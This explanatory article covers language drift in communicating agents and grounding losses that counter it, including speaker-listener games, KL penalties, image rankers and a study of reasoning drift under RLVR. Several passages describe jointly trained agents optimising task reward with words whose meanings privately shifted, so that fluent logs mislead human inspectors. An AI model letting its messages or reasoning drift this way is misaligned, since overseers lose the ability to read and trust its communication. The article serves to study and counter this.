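# Visual and multimodal grounding losses against drift of word meaning in communicating agents

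## How trained agents come to change the meaning of words

In machine learning, language drift is the movement of an agent's messages away from the human language it first learned. It can start when developers train agents that already produce English to do a task together, adjusting them according to how well the task goes. The messages may still look like English while some of the words change meaning. One family of remedies adds a grounding loss, an extra training term that scores each message by how well it fits the image or other perceptual input it describes. This ties the words to something outside the conversation.

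Human languages drift too, and *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) recounts how linguists have studied the process since the early twentieth century. Human speakers mostly pick up changes from one another and so still understand each other, but when two agents practise only with each other, their words take on meanings that nobody else shares.

### Speaker and listener

In the basic setting, a speaker produces a message and a listener acts on it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), both agents get the same two pictures, a target and a distractor, but only the speaker is told which is the target. The speaker writes a sentence, the listener picks a picture, and the reward is 1 for the right picture and −1 for the wrong one.

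*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard two-stage pipeline for training goal-oriented dialogue agents. During pretraining, the agent imitates text that people wrote, such as captions or conversations. During fine-tuning, it practises the task and learns from success and failure. Fine-tuning is needed because imitation alone tends to produce agents that are fluent but poor at the task. For example, when asked to book a restaurant, they recommend somewhere generic. Ideally the agent would practise with people, but it needs far more practice than people can supply, so a second model replaces the human partner. The messages are then read only by another program, which is often still learning.

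The usual method of learning from success is the policy gradient. The speaker assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws its message at random from those probabilities. Once the listener has acted, the speaker receives a reward in the form of a single number. Training then shifts the speaker's parameters to make the message more probable if the reward was good and less probable if it was bad, in proportion to the size of the reward. The update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the message, and REINFORCE is its basic form. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an informative exchange has its probability "pushed up" and a poor one has it pushed down. This gives the speaker very little information, because the reward measures only how the round ended, not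 whether the words were the right ones.

### Two objects, two words

Suppose one picture always shows a cat and the other a dog, and the speaker has just two words, "cat" and "dog". The agents win every round if both follow English, lose every round if only the speaker swaps the words, and win every round again if the listener learns the swap too.

| Share of rounds won | Listener follows English | Listener follows the swap |
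|---|---|---|
| Speaker follows English | 100% | 0% |
| Speaker follows the swap | 0% | 100% |

The reward depends on which picture was the target and which one the listener picked, not on the message. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, formalize this argument with a game of two observations and two messages in which two strategies earn the maximum reward, but only one of them is English.

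The reward permits a swap, but whether training produces one depends on how the agents start. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker uses the English word for what it sees, and *q* the probability that the listener reads a word in its English sense. The pair wins when both follow English or both depart from it, so the expected share of rounds won is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Raising either probability helps only if the other is above one half, so each agent moves towards whatever the other does more often than not. Jacob and colleagues proved that if *p* + *q* starts below 1, joint training ends in the complete swap. For example, a listener that reads words correctly 70% of the time, paired with a speaker that is right 20% of the time, unlearns English faster than the speaker learns it. If the speaker is right 40% of the time, the same listener pulls the pair back to English.

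When both agents start well, the words keep their meanings, at least for agents this simple, with one adjustable number each. Real vocabularies have thousands of words, and pretraining leaves some of them poorly learned. Lu and colleagues tested a small version of this situation, using objects with five properties, five possible values for each property, and an invented language with one word per value. Pretraining brought the agents to about 65% on both the task and the correct use of words. Training on task success alone then raised both scores on objects the agents had not seen before, much as expected from the two-word argument, but the task score ended higher than the language score. The two agents had come to communicate successfully using some words in ways that didn't match the original language.

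A task can also favour one misreading over another, unlike the symmetrical cat-and-dog game. Jacob and colleagues trained a pair of agents on a strategy game in which an instructor issues written commands and an executor moves the units. Both agents first learned to imitate human players, and joint training on wins and losses then raised their win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%. The instructor could choose only among 500 commands taken from the human data, so its grammar could not decay, but the executor still sometimes built a different unit from the one named in the command. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other words. Jacob and colleagues suspect this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in that game, so an executor that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" does better. When they trained one executor with separate instructors for several variants of the game, the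 mismatch between the unit named and the unit built fell by about a third.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues sort drift into three kinds, which are easiest to see with a single target picture, such as a black cat asleep on a red sofa.

Structural drift, which some papers call syntactic drift, is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, a speaker might write "cat sofa sofa cat red". A person may still guess the right picture, but this is no longer English. A speaker can drop articles and verb endings because the task reward does not depend on them.

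In semantic drift, the message no longer literally fits what it describes. For example, the speaker writes "A dog is asleep on a red sofa", a grammatical sentence that is false of the picture. The cat-and-dog swap is semantic drift, and so is a case that Lu and colleagues cite from a translation experiment, where "an old teaching" stood for "an old man".

Pragmatic drift is harder to catch because the sentence is both fluent and true, so Lazaridou and colleagues had to look for it by comparing the trained listener with human listeners. If the distractor shows the same cat asleep on a blue sofa and the speaker writes "A cat is asleep", a person could only guess which image is meant. The trained listener picks the red sofa every time, because over thousands of rounds "asleep" has become associated with red sofas and "sleeping" with blue ones. Lu and colleagues list a different third type, "functional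 drift", in which the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out another trade.

### Negotiators and guessing games

Researchers encountered the problem before they had these names for it. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently and privately. The agents first imitated 5,808 human negotiations and then practised against a copy of the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues kept that copy fixed because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", and they added one imitation update after every four updates on reward. They did not report a measurement of the divergence, so the paper is better evidence that the problem was noticeable than of how large it was.

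In a visual guessing game by Das and colleagues, a questioner bot and an answerer bot talked about a photograph that only the answerer could see, and the questioner then had to pick it out of a line-up. The pair improved when the bots trained by talking to each other. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, then put people in the questioner's place for 560 games, half with the answerer trained by imitation and half with the one fine-tuned by talking with the questioner bot. They found no significant difference between the two answerers, which shows that a gain between bots need not carry over to a human partner. Drift in word meaning could explain this result, but the experiment did not test whether any words had changed meaning.

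The clearest early case is Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*. Their game has a questioner, an answerer, and a guesser that reads the dialogue and picks one object in a picture. Models trained only by imitation won 41.7% of games, while people won 84.4%. Zhu and colleagues then trained different combinations of the three models through self-talk and asked people to rank the resulting questions by how interpretable and relevant to the image they were.

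| Models updated during self-talk | Games won | Average rank of questions (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 58.2% | 1.71 |
| Questioner and answerer | 65.1% | 1.97 |
| Questioner and guesser | 63.1% | 2.71 |
| All three | 82.9% | 4.98 |
| All three, with unnatural questions removed | 81.3% | 3.53 |

When all three models adapted to one another, the team came close to human performance, but its questions ranked last of the five almost every time. Typical faults were questions like "is it in front left front left front left?" and answers of "n/a" where a yes or no was needed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the guesser, which learned to tolerate the shifted language and kept rewarding it. As a partial fix, they deleted repetitive questions before the guesser could read them, which lowered success by 1.6 percentage points and restored some, but not all, of the readability.

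### Why readable messages matter

A team that wins 83% of its games in garbled English is less useful to people than one that wins as often in natural language. Das and colleagues gave the main reasons: people can inspect the logs of a conversation in natural language, and they can take the place of either agent, for instance when a visually impaired user asks a bot about a photograph. Both uses depend on the words keeping their ordinary meaning. Structural drift is at least easy to notice. A log of fluent sentences in which "swordman" means "spearman" is worse for an inspector, who has no reason to doubt it.

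The same arrangement is now common with large language models. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) describes natural language as the predominant medium between such agents, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes work that trains collaborating agents jointly on a shared task objective. The 2017 experiments also had English messages and a joint reward. The two-word argument shows only what the reward allows, so it cannot establish whether today's much larger models drift as far as those small ones did.

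### What "grounding" means here

Talking about pictures was not enough to keep the agents in the guessing games using English. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the guesser connected the agents' words to objects in the photograph, but it was changing along with the other models.

In work on language drift, grounding means a measured link between a message and a perceptual input. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measure this link with a separate model, pretrained on captioned photographs, that scores how well an English message matches an image. The score is part of the speaker's reward. In the cat-and-dog game, a speaker that wrote "dog" for a cat would still win the round if the listener had learned the swap, but its caption score would be lower.

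Philosophers and cognitive scientists also use "grounding" for the much larger question of how a symbol comes to mean anything to the system that uses it. A grounding loss does not answer that question. A high score means only that the message matches the picture in roughly the way captions matched pictures in the scorer's training data.

In a looser technical sense, Das and colleagues call a language "grounded" when two bots, starting from meaningless symbols, settle on "X" as the way to ask about colour. That code is consistently linked to what the answerer sees, but so is a language in which "cat" and "dog" have swapped meanings. A consistent link is therefore not enough to prevent drift. It must be the link that English speakers make, which is why the scorer learns from captions that people wrote.

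## What a language-model penalty can and cannot hold in place

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so developers can use one to keep a speaker's messages close to English. They either reward the speaker for messages that are probable English or penalise it for moving away from its pretrained version. The two methods can differ in whether they take the picture into account, which largely determines whether they can stop a word from changing its meaning.

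### The two penalties

Lee and colleagues used the log-probability reward in a translation game, where a speaker turns French into English and a listener turns the English into German. The speaker's total reward *R* is

R = r + β log p_LM(m)

Here *m* is the message, *r* is the task reward, and p_LM(m) is the probability of the whole message under a language model trained on English text. The number β sets how much the language-model term counts relative to the task reward. The log of a probability is never above zero, and it becomes more negative as the message becomes less likely. It is a sum with one term per word. Lee and colleagues tried giving the agent each word's term as a separate reward, but performance got worse, perhaps because the steady language signal overwhelmed the rarer task signal.

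The KL penalty compares the speaker with its earlier self. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write text that people preferred:

R = r − β log [ π(m | x) / ρ(m | x) ]

The input is *x*, π is the speaker in training, and ρ is the frozen pretrained version, known as the reference model. The penalty is zero if π and ρ give the message the same probability. The log ratio, averaged over the speaker's own messages, is the KL divergence of π from ρ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for training language models on human preferences.

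The KL penalty is equivalent to a log-probability reward under ρ plus a bonus for varied output. Without that bonus, the log-probability reward favours stock phrases. Lee and colleagues added a separate bonus for variety, but their speaker still overused quotation marks, which are common in language-model training text but rare in captions.

### Swapping words when the model has no picture

The language model in the log-probability reward receives only the message. As in the two-word game, the task reward stays the same if both agents swap "cat" and "dog". The language term changes only if the swap changes how probable the sentences are as English, and "A dog is asleep on a red sofa" is about as probable as the same sentence about a cat. If every swapped message is exactly as probable as the original, the whole objective is unchanged, so it does not favour English over the swap. A KL penalty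 has the same weakness if its reference model does not receive the picture. It also depends on the variety of the speaker's output, but swapping two words does not change that.

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, called a KL penalty of this kind "a weak form of grounding" and warned that "red" might come to refer to blue. In their game, a sender describes a photograph and a receiver has to find it among 127 others. The agents knew no English at the start, and the penalty pulled their messages towards a language model trained on captions. The agents succeeded 52.51% of the time with the penalty and 95.65% without it. A receiver trained on real captions also scored 52.51%.

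Havrylov and Titov also measured how far the receiver's confidence in the right picture fell when they deleted the most important word of a message. The drop was 0.258 with the penalty, 0.193 without it and 0.287 for real captions. The penalty therefore moved the messages towards the English pattern, in which a few content words carry most of the information. They did not check what those words referred to, so the claim about "red" is an argument that their results do not test. Their agents also started with no English meanings to lose, whereas a pretrained speaker starts with the right ones.

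Most pairs of words are not equally common, so a swap usually incurs a penalty. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the language model gives "child" a probability of 0.02 in the gap in "a ___ sitting on a rock", and "punk" a probability of 0.0005. "Child" is 40 times as likely, so writing "punk" instead lowers the log-probability by ln 40, or about 3.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the rest of the sentence is equally likely after either word, the log-probability of the whole message falls by the same amount. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.37. With the picture game's rewards of 1 and −1, the swap would still increase the speaker's expected reward, after the penalty, if it raised the success rate by more than about 18 percentage points. Swapping two equally likely words, perhaps "boy" and "girl", would incur no penalty.

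Lee and colleagues found that one of their models wrote "punk" in 15 of 35 test sentences where the English reference had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. They saw such substitutions in speakers trained on task reward alone and, less often, in speakers that also had the language-model reward. The language-model score did not reveal the problem. Speakers with the language-model reward but no grounding loss wrote slightly more probable English than speakers with both, yet their messages were further from the reference translations.

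A language model can catch some word swaps from context, even without the picture. If a speaker has swapped "cat" and "dog", it may produce "The cat barked at the postman", which is improbable. But the model only compares words with other words, so it would miss the swap if the speaker had also swapped "barked" and "meowed". Swaps are also harder to catch in short captions, which have fewer places where a swapped word can clash with its neighbours.

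### Reference models that receive the picture

Lazaridou and colleagues credit their KL penalty to Havrylov and Titov, but they changed the reference model to the pretrained captioner from which the speaker started. This captioner receives the target picture, so if the picture shows a cat, the penalty for saying "dog" depends on how likely the captioner is to use that word for that picture.

The table below compares the two kinds of reference model, again with invented probabilities. The penalties are for a speaker that gives the new word the same probability it gave the old one, so the extra penalty before multiplying by β is the log of the ratio.

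| Swap | Model without the picture | Captioner with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A child called "punk" | 0.02 against 0.0005: 3.7 nats | 0.4 against 0.0001: 8.3 nats |
| A cat called "dog" | 0.01 against 0.01: 0 nats | 0.6 against 0.003: 5.3 nats |

A KL penalty towards a captioner is thus already a form of grounding, because the captioner learned from human captions which words fit which pictures, and the penalty passes that knowledge on. The input can also be text. In the translation game, a penalty towards the pretrained French-to-English speaker would have discouraged "punk" wherever the French sentence contained "enfant". Lee and colleagues instead compared grounding with an unconditional language model, so their experiment does not show how much pictures add to a KL penalty that already takes the source sentence into account.

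Large language models are usually trained with a reference model that receives the same prompt. The penalty for diverging from that reference protects a word's meaning only if the prompt contains what the word describes. If an agent writes about a scene that its reference model cannot access, the penalty measures only how typical the text is of English in general.

Lazaridou and colleagues scored their speakers' messages with two language models, one with access to the picture and one without. A score closer to zero means a more probable message.

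| Speaker | Log-probability without the picture | Log-probability with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner before task training | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Trained on task reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Trained on task reward, with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage, but these scores do not show how much of that damage was to meaning, because broken grammar lowers both scores too. Without the penalty, the speaker produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. With the penalty, one message was "mike is sitting on the tent", in which Lazaridou and colleagues mark "on" as wrong. Even with the penalty, people understood the speaker less often than the original captioner.

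### Where the conditional penalty is too weak

How much a KL penalty can resist depends on β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the speaker that does best under the combined objective: it gives each message a probability proportional to

ρ(m | x) × exp( r(x, m) / β )

The reward multiplies the reference model's preference by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. For the picture of the cat, the captioner prefers "cat" to "dog" by 200 to 1. If the listener has already learned the swap, so that "dog" earns a reward of 1 and "cat" earns −1, the reward favours "dog" by a factor of exp(2/β). With β at 1, this factor is about 7, and the best speaker still says "cat" 27 times as often as "dog". With β at 0.1, it is about 485 million, and the speaker says "dog" practically every time. The two words are equally likely when β is about 0.38.

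The penalty makes English the better choice for the pair, because it applies only to the swap. But when β is small, neither agent gains by being the only one to return to English, just as in the game without a penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to the listener, so the listener has no reason to switch back first.

Rare words have even less protection. A captioner trained on few images of ocelots and margays, two similar wild cats, might give the two names probabilities of 0.004 and 0.003 for either animal. Swapping them would raise the penalty by at most 0.3 nats before multiplying by β. The training signal is weak too, because few messages contain either word.

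A poor reference model causes problems even when β is large. If the captioner barely uses the picture, the penalty is close to an unconditional one. If the captioner already misuses a word, the penalty makes that mistake harder to correct in training.

Developers also have reasons to keep β low. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model move further from its starting point earned more reward but made the text less natural. Runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from it, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the distance near a target. Developers have sometimes dropped the penalty for recent reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large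 open model, reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in areas such as mathematics.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) claim to prove that meaning can be protected only by giving up task success. If they are right, a stronger penalty would be a poor remedy. They study text-only models that write out their reasoning before answering. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, and nothing scores the reasoning. The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions.

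Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence between the model's distribution and an ideal distribution of what people would write, averaged over prompts and covering both the reasoning and the answer. The human distribution depends on the prompt, so swapping two words would normally count as drift. The divergence runs in the opposite direction to the usual training penalty, which is high when the model writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write. Drift is instead high when the model hardly ever writes things that people do write. A speaker that always gave a picture the same ordinary caption would receive a moderate penalty but have infinite drift, because it would never produce the other captions people write.

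They prove three theorems:

- Training on answers alone puts no limit on drift. A model can move towards the reasoning that people are least likely to write and still keep or improve its score, as long as it gets the answers right.
- Supervised fine-tuning does have a limit, provided that the model never fits its training text worse than it did at the start. The limit may be high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuned model could drift more than a particular RLVR model.
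- For any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward.

The paper's claim that readable reasoning lowers performance rests on the third theorem, but the proof does not require the reasoning to change. The highest-scoring model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, and a model that never gives them has infinite drift by definition. Suppose that people get a certain question right 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down. A model that copies their reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats. At 99.99% the drift is 0.60 nats, and it keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the reasoning is still ordinary English.

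Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts as language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words in a new sense. This is a fair point about a model that keeps the faulty reasoning. But the model could instead write the clear, correct solution that a few people would have found. That would also count as drift, because the model would produce this solution far more often than people do, yet anyone could read it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning lowers reward. As Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, it also doesn't show how much a given cap would reduce reward.

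Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally. They point instead to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, where a language penalty made the text more readable but hurt performance. This is evidence of a tradeoff in one case, though they doubt whether mixing languages is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

Their experiments compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and had three other small models guess the original model's final answer without seeing the question. The readability column below gives the area under the curve of differences across those ten points. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was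 harder to follow.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Correct after fine-tuning | Readability, RLVR minus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The "before" figures count a right answer even if the model then went on to generate further questions. The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR were also worse than the fine-tuned ones at following the reasoning of their counterparts from other training runs, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

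Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of reasoning and changed their language in doing so. This explanation is plausible but rests on three models and one dataset. Guessing the answer is also an indirect test of whether words have kept their meaning, since clumsy or badly ordered reasoning would lower the score too. One Llama example does look like semantic drift. In a problem where a man pays a groomer $100, less a 30% discount, to groom his dog, the model writes that "the cost of the dog is $100" before correctly answering $70.

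These runs probably do not test a KL penalty, because Sullivan and Koller trained with DAPO, whose published version has none, and they list no value of β among their settings. They also exclude multimodal models to keep the analysis manageable, so neither their theorems nor their experiments cover agents whose words describe a picture.

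## How a grounding loss is computed

A language model that never receives the picture cannot detect a swap of "cat" and "dog". A grounding loss therefore uses a second model, an image ranker, to score how well an agent's message matches the target picture and each of several distractors. Lee and colleagues kept their ranker fixed while training the agents.

### From message to reward

The ranker first turns the message *m* into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the translation game). It turns the target picture and each distractor into vectors of the same length. It then computes a similarity score s(i, m) between the message and each image *i*, usually by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of the target, written i*, is

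p_G(i* | m) = exp s(i*, m) / Σ_k exp s(i_k, m)

The sum runs over all K candidates, including the target. The grounding loss is −log p_G(i* | m), which approaches zero as the ranker becomes certain of the target. Subtracting a loss is the same as adding a reward, so a speaker with both a language-model term and a grounding term receives

R = r + β_LM log p_LM(m) + β_G log p_G(i* | m)

Here *r* is again the task reward, and β_G sets the weight of the grounding term.

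Suppose the target shows a child sitting on a rock, and that the ranker gives these invented scores to a correct message and to one with the "punk" swap:

| Image | "A child sits on a rock" | "A punk sits on a rock" |
|---|---|---|
| Child on a rock (target) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Teenager in a leather jacket on a rock | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Goat on a rock | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty rocky beach | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of the target** | **0.79** | **0.40** |

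The logs of the two probabilities are −0.24 and −0.91, so with β_G at 1, writing "punk" lowers the speaker's total reward by 0.68. If the task reward is 1 for the right picture and −1 for the wrong one, the swap increases the total reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 34 percentage points. The penalty stays the same even if the listener has learned the swap, because the ranker is a separate model. It also doesn't depend on how common the words are. A language model without the picture might not detect a swap of "boy" and "girl", but the swap would lower the ranker's score whenever the distractors for a picture of a boy include a girl.

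### VSE++ and the hinge loss

The ranker in the translation game was a VSE++ model. Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017) developed this design in *VSE++* to find images by caption and captions by image. An image network extracts features from the photograph, a recurrent network encodes the caption, and a linear layer maps each into a shared space. The model scales both vectors to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1.

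VSE++ learns from pairs of images and human captions. For a matching pair (i, c), its loss is

ℓ(i, c) = max_c′ [α + s(i, c′) − s(i, c)]₊ + max_i′ [α + s(i′, c) − s(i, c)]₊

The bracket [x]₊ means *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the first term, c′ is the wrong caption that scores highest for the image. In the second, i′ is the wrong image that scores highest for the caption. Both terms are zero when the correct pair scores at least the margin α higher than each of these wrong pairs.

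Earlier models added up the violations from all the wrong captions and images instead of using only the largest. Faghri and colleagues argue that many small violations can then outweigh one serious one, even though a single closer rival is enough to make the top result wrong. On 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard captioning dataset, their best model ranked the right image first for 52.0% of captions, against 43.7% for the same model with the summed loss. Searching the whole training set for the hardest rival would be slow, so they search only the current batch. A batch of about 45 random pairs has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong caption from the hardest tenth of the dataset.

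Lee and colleagues give no formula for turning VSE++ scores into a probability. They write the grounding term as log p_G(image | message), but they also say that they add the "ranking loss" to the reward. One possibility is a softmax over the scores, which would need a scaling factor because with raw cosines and 100 candidates the target's probability could never exceed 7%, even for a perfect match. The other is to use the negative of the image half of the hinge loss directly.

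In the four-image example, both versions penalise "punk". With a margin of 1, the hinge loss is 0.9 for "punk" and zero for "child", since 1 + 1.0 − 3.0 is negative. Once the target leads by at least the margin, the hinge loss is zero, while the softmax still gives a small and shrinking reward for widening the lead.

### The distractors decide which words are held

If the three distractors are instead an empty kitchen, a motorway and a plate of fruit, and each scores −4 for either message, the target's probability is 0.997 with "child" and 0.988 with "punk". The target's own scores are still 3.0 and 1.5. The penalty for the swap falls from 0.68 to 0.01, and under the hinge loss it is zero. Only the target contains a rock, so the word "rock" identifies it almost regardless of what the speaker calls the child.

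If the teenager were instead an unmistakable punk, with a score of 3.0 for "A punk sits on a rock", the target's probability under that message would fall to 0.16 and the penalty would be 1.57. A grounding loss therefore protects a word's meaning to the extent that the word is needed to tell the target from the distractors.

The choice of wrong answers also affects what a model learns from speech. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained a model to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of wrong ones, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from what the model had learned. The classifier's accuracy was 64.6% when the wrong clips came from other recordings by the same speaker, but 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers, probably because the model could then often pick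 out the true continuation by voice alone.

*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a captioner trained with the softmax reward, both with and without hard distractors, which are images chosen because they resemble the target. The ranker was a frozen copy of CLIP, a model that learned to match text and images from 400 million pairs. During training, each target normally had 99 random distractors. In the harder versions, five or ten of the 99 were instead the images most similar to the target. The test candidates were always random.

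| Distractors in training | Right image, COCO | Right image, Conceptual Captions | Right image, Flickr | Overlap with human captions, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 random | 84.8% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 32.3 |
| 5 hard, 94 random | 84.9% | 82.3% | 79.8% | 29.9 |
| 10 hard, 89 random | 85.2% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 29.2 |

The last column is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a text shares with human references. Hard distractors barely changed retrieval and moved the captions further from human wording. Dessì and colleagues suspect that the harder task led the captioner to overfit the quirks of the frozen ranker. Hard distractors ought to help individual words keep their meanings, but the experiment did not test this.

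Another problem with very hard distractors is that some fit the message as well as the target does. If a second photograph also shows a child on a rock and scores 3.0, the correct message cannot give the target a probability above one half. The speaker then gains by adding any detail, true or not, that the ranker associates with the target. Faghri and colleagues give a related reason for searching only within random batches, which seldom contain the most misleading distractors.

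### The log K ceiling

The number of candidates limits how much a grounding loss can show about a message. Suppose *K* images are drawn independently at random from the same collection, one of them is the target, and the speaker sees only the target. Before the message, the target is equally likely to be in any position in the line-up, so the uncertainty about its position is log *K*. After the message, the remaining uncertainty is at most the average grounding loss, *L*, because no ranker can have an average loss below the true uncertainty. The message has therefore supplied at least log *K* − *L* nats of information about the position.

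The message cannot carry more information about the target's position than about the target picture itself, since it depends on the line-up only through that picture. This gives

I(message; image) ≥ log K − L

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the image. Van den Oord and colleagues derived this bound for a loss of the same form, which they named InfoNCE. Since *L* cannot be negative, the bound can never certify more than log K: 1.4 nats with four candidates, 3.0 with 20 and 4.6 with 100. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7.

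*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true mutual information probably exceeds log K for natural images, which makes the bound loose. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that, in this case, a sufficiently powerful model can be expected to approach log K within a few passes through the data. The InfoNCE estimate is best read as a lower bound on mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) argues that InfoNCE should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information.

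Because of the ceiling, a speaker gets almost no further training signal once the ranker can find the target. If "A child sits on a rock" has a loss of 0.01 among 100 random photographs, the speaker can gain at most 0.01 times β_G by adding detail. It therefore gains almost nothing by mentioning that the child's hat is red, and is barely penalized for calling the hat blue as long as the picture remains easy to find.

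Agents tend to drop information that their task doesn't need, at least when they invent a language from scratch. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a sender received an eight-bit number and a receiver already knew some of the bits. The sender could have transmitted the whole number, but after successful training its messages carried close to the minimum, the number of bits the receiver lacked. The effect may be weaker for a pretrained speaker, because it begins with a full English vocabulary and a language-model penalty helps to preserve it.

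The ranker can have a similar weakness. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added matching but meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, then trained a VSE++ model from scratch and fine-tuned CLIP on the result. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and neglected other information that the captions shared with the images. Ordinary datasets lack these identifiers, but their captions for the same photograph may differ, with one mentioning "a red car" and another "a car on a street". Bleeker and colleagues argue that training favours what all the captions share, such as the car. A ranker with this bias would do little to keep the meaning of "red" from drifting.

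Mutual information also stays the same if a speaker consistently swaps "child" and "punk". The swap raises the loss only because the ranker learned from human captions.

### Frozen and co-trained rankers

The penalty therefore depends on whether the ranker keeps learning. If developers update it on the speaker's own messages, paired with the pictures they describe, it can learn the agents' private code just as a listener can. After enough photographs of children labelled "punk", the target's score under "A punk sits on a rock" might rise from 1.5 to 3.0. Its probability would then be 0.75, close to the 0.79 for "child", and the penalty for using "punk" instead of "child" would almost disappear.

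A frozen ranker cannot learn the swap, but any mistakes it makes also stay fixed, and the speaker has all of training to find them. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) offers one compromise: it fine-tunes a CLIP-based scorer on faulty captions from earlier captioners, including captions that end too soon, before using it as a reward.

To protect the English meanings of words, the frozen part of the ranker must include the link between words and pictures, not just the image encoder. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave each of two agents a frozen image encoder and a text module with random starting weights. The agents developed shared sequences of tokens that carried information about photographs, but nothing tied those tokens to their English meanings.

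### Rewards and differentiable losses

The ranker is differentiable, so in principle it could show how each change to its input would raise the score. But the speaker draws each word at random from its probabilities, and gradients cannot pass through this step. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018), which trained a captioner to make its captions match their own images better than a batch of distractors, points out this problem and uses REINFORCE, as Lee and colleagues did. With this method, if "A punk sits on a rock" scores badly, training makes both "punk" and "rock" less likely. It takes many messages for training to single out the word that caused the low score.

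REINFORCE also needs a baseline, a typical reward that training subtracts from the actual one. The log of a probability is never positive, so without a baseline even the correct message, at −0.24, would become less probable. With a baseline of −0.6, the net reward is 0.36 for "child" and −0.31 for "punk". Dessì and colleagues found that retrieval accuracy was 34.3% without a baseline and 97.8% when the baseline was a running average of past rewards. They report about 86% for what appears to be the same set-up in another comparison, so the difference between using a baseline and not using one is more informative than the exact accuracies.

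The alternative is to make the message itself differentiable. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces each sampled word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. If the speaker gives word *j* the probability p_j, the weight of that word is

y_j = exp[(g_j + log p_j) / τ] / Σ_k exp[(g_k + log p_k) / τ]

The g terms are random noise, and the temperature τ controls how close the mixture comes to a single word. Gradients can then flow from the ranker back to the weight of each word, so "punk" and "rock" receive separate corrections. In Kharitonov and colleagues' number game, more than half of training runs succeeded with this method, compared with about a fifth with REINFORCE.

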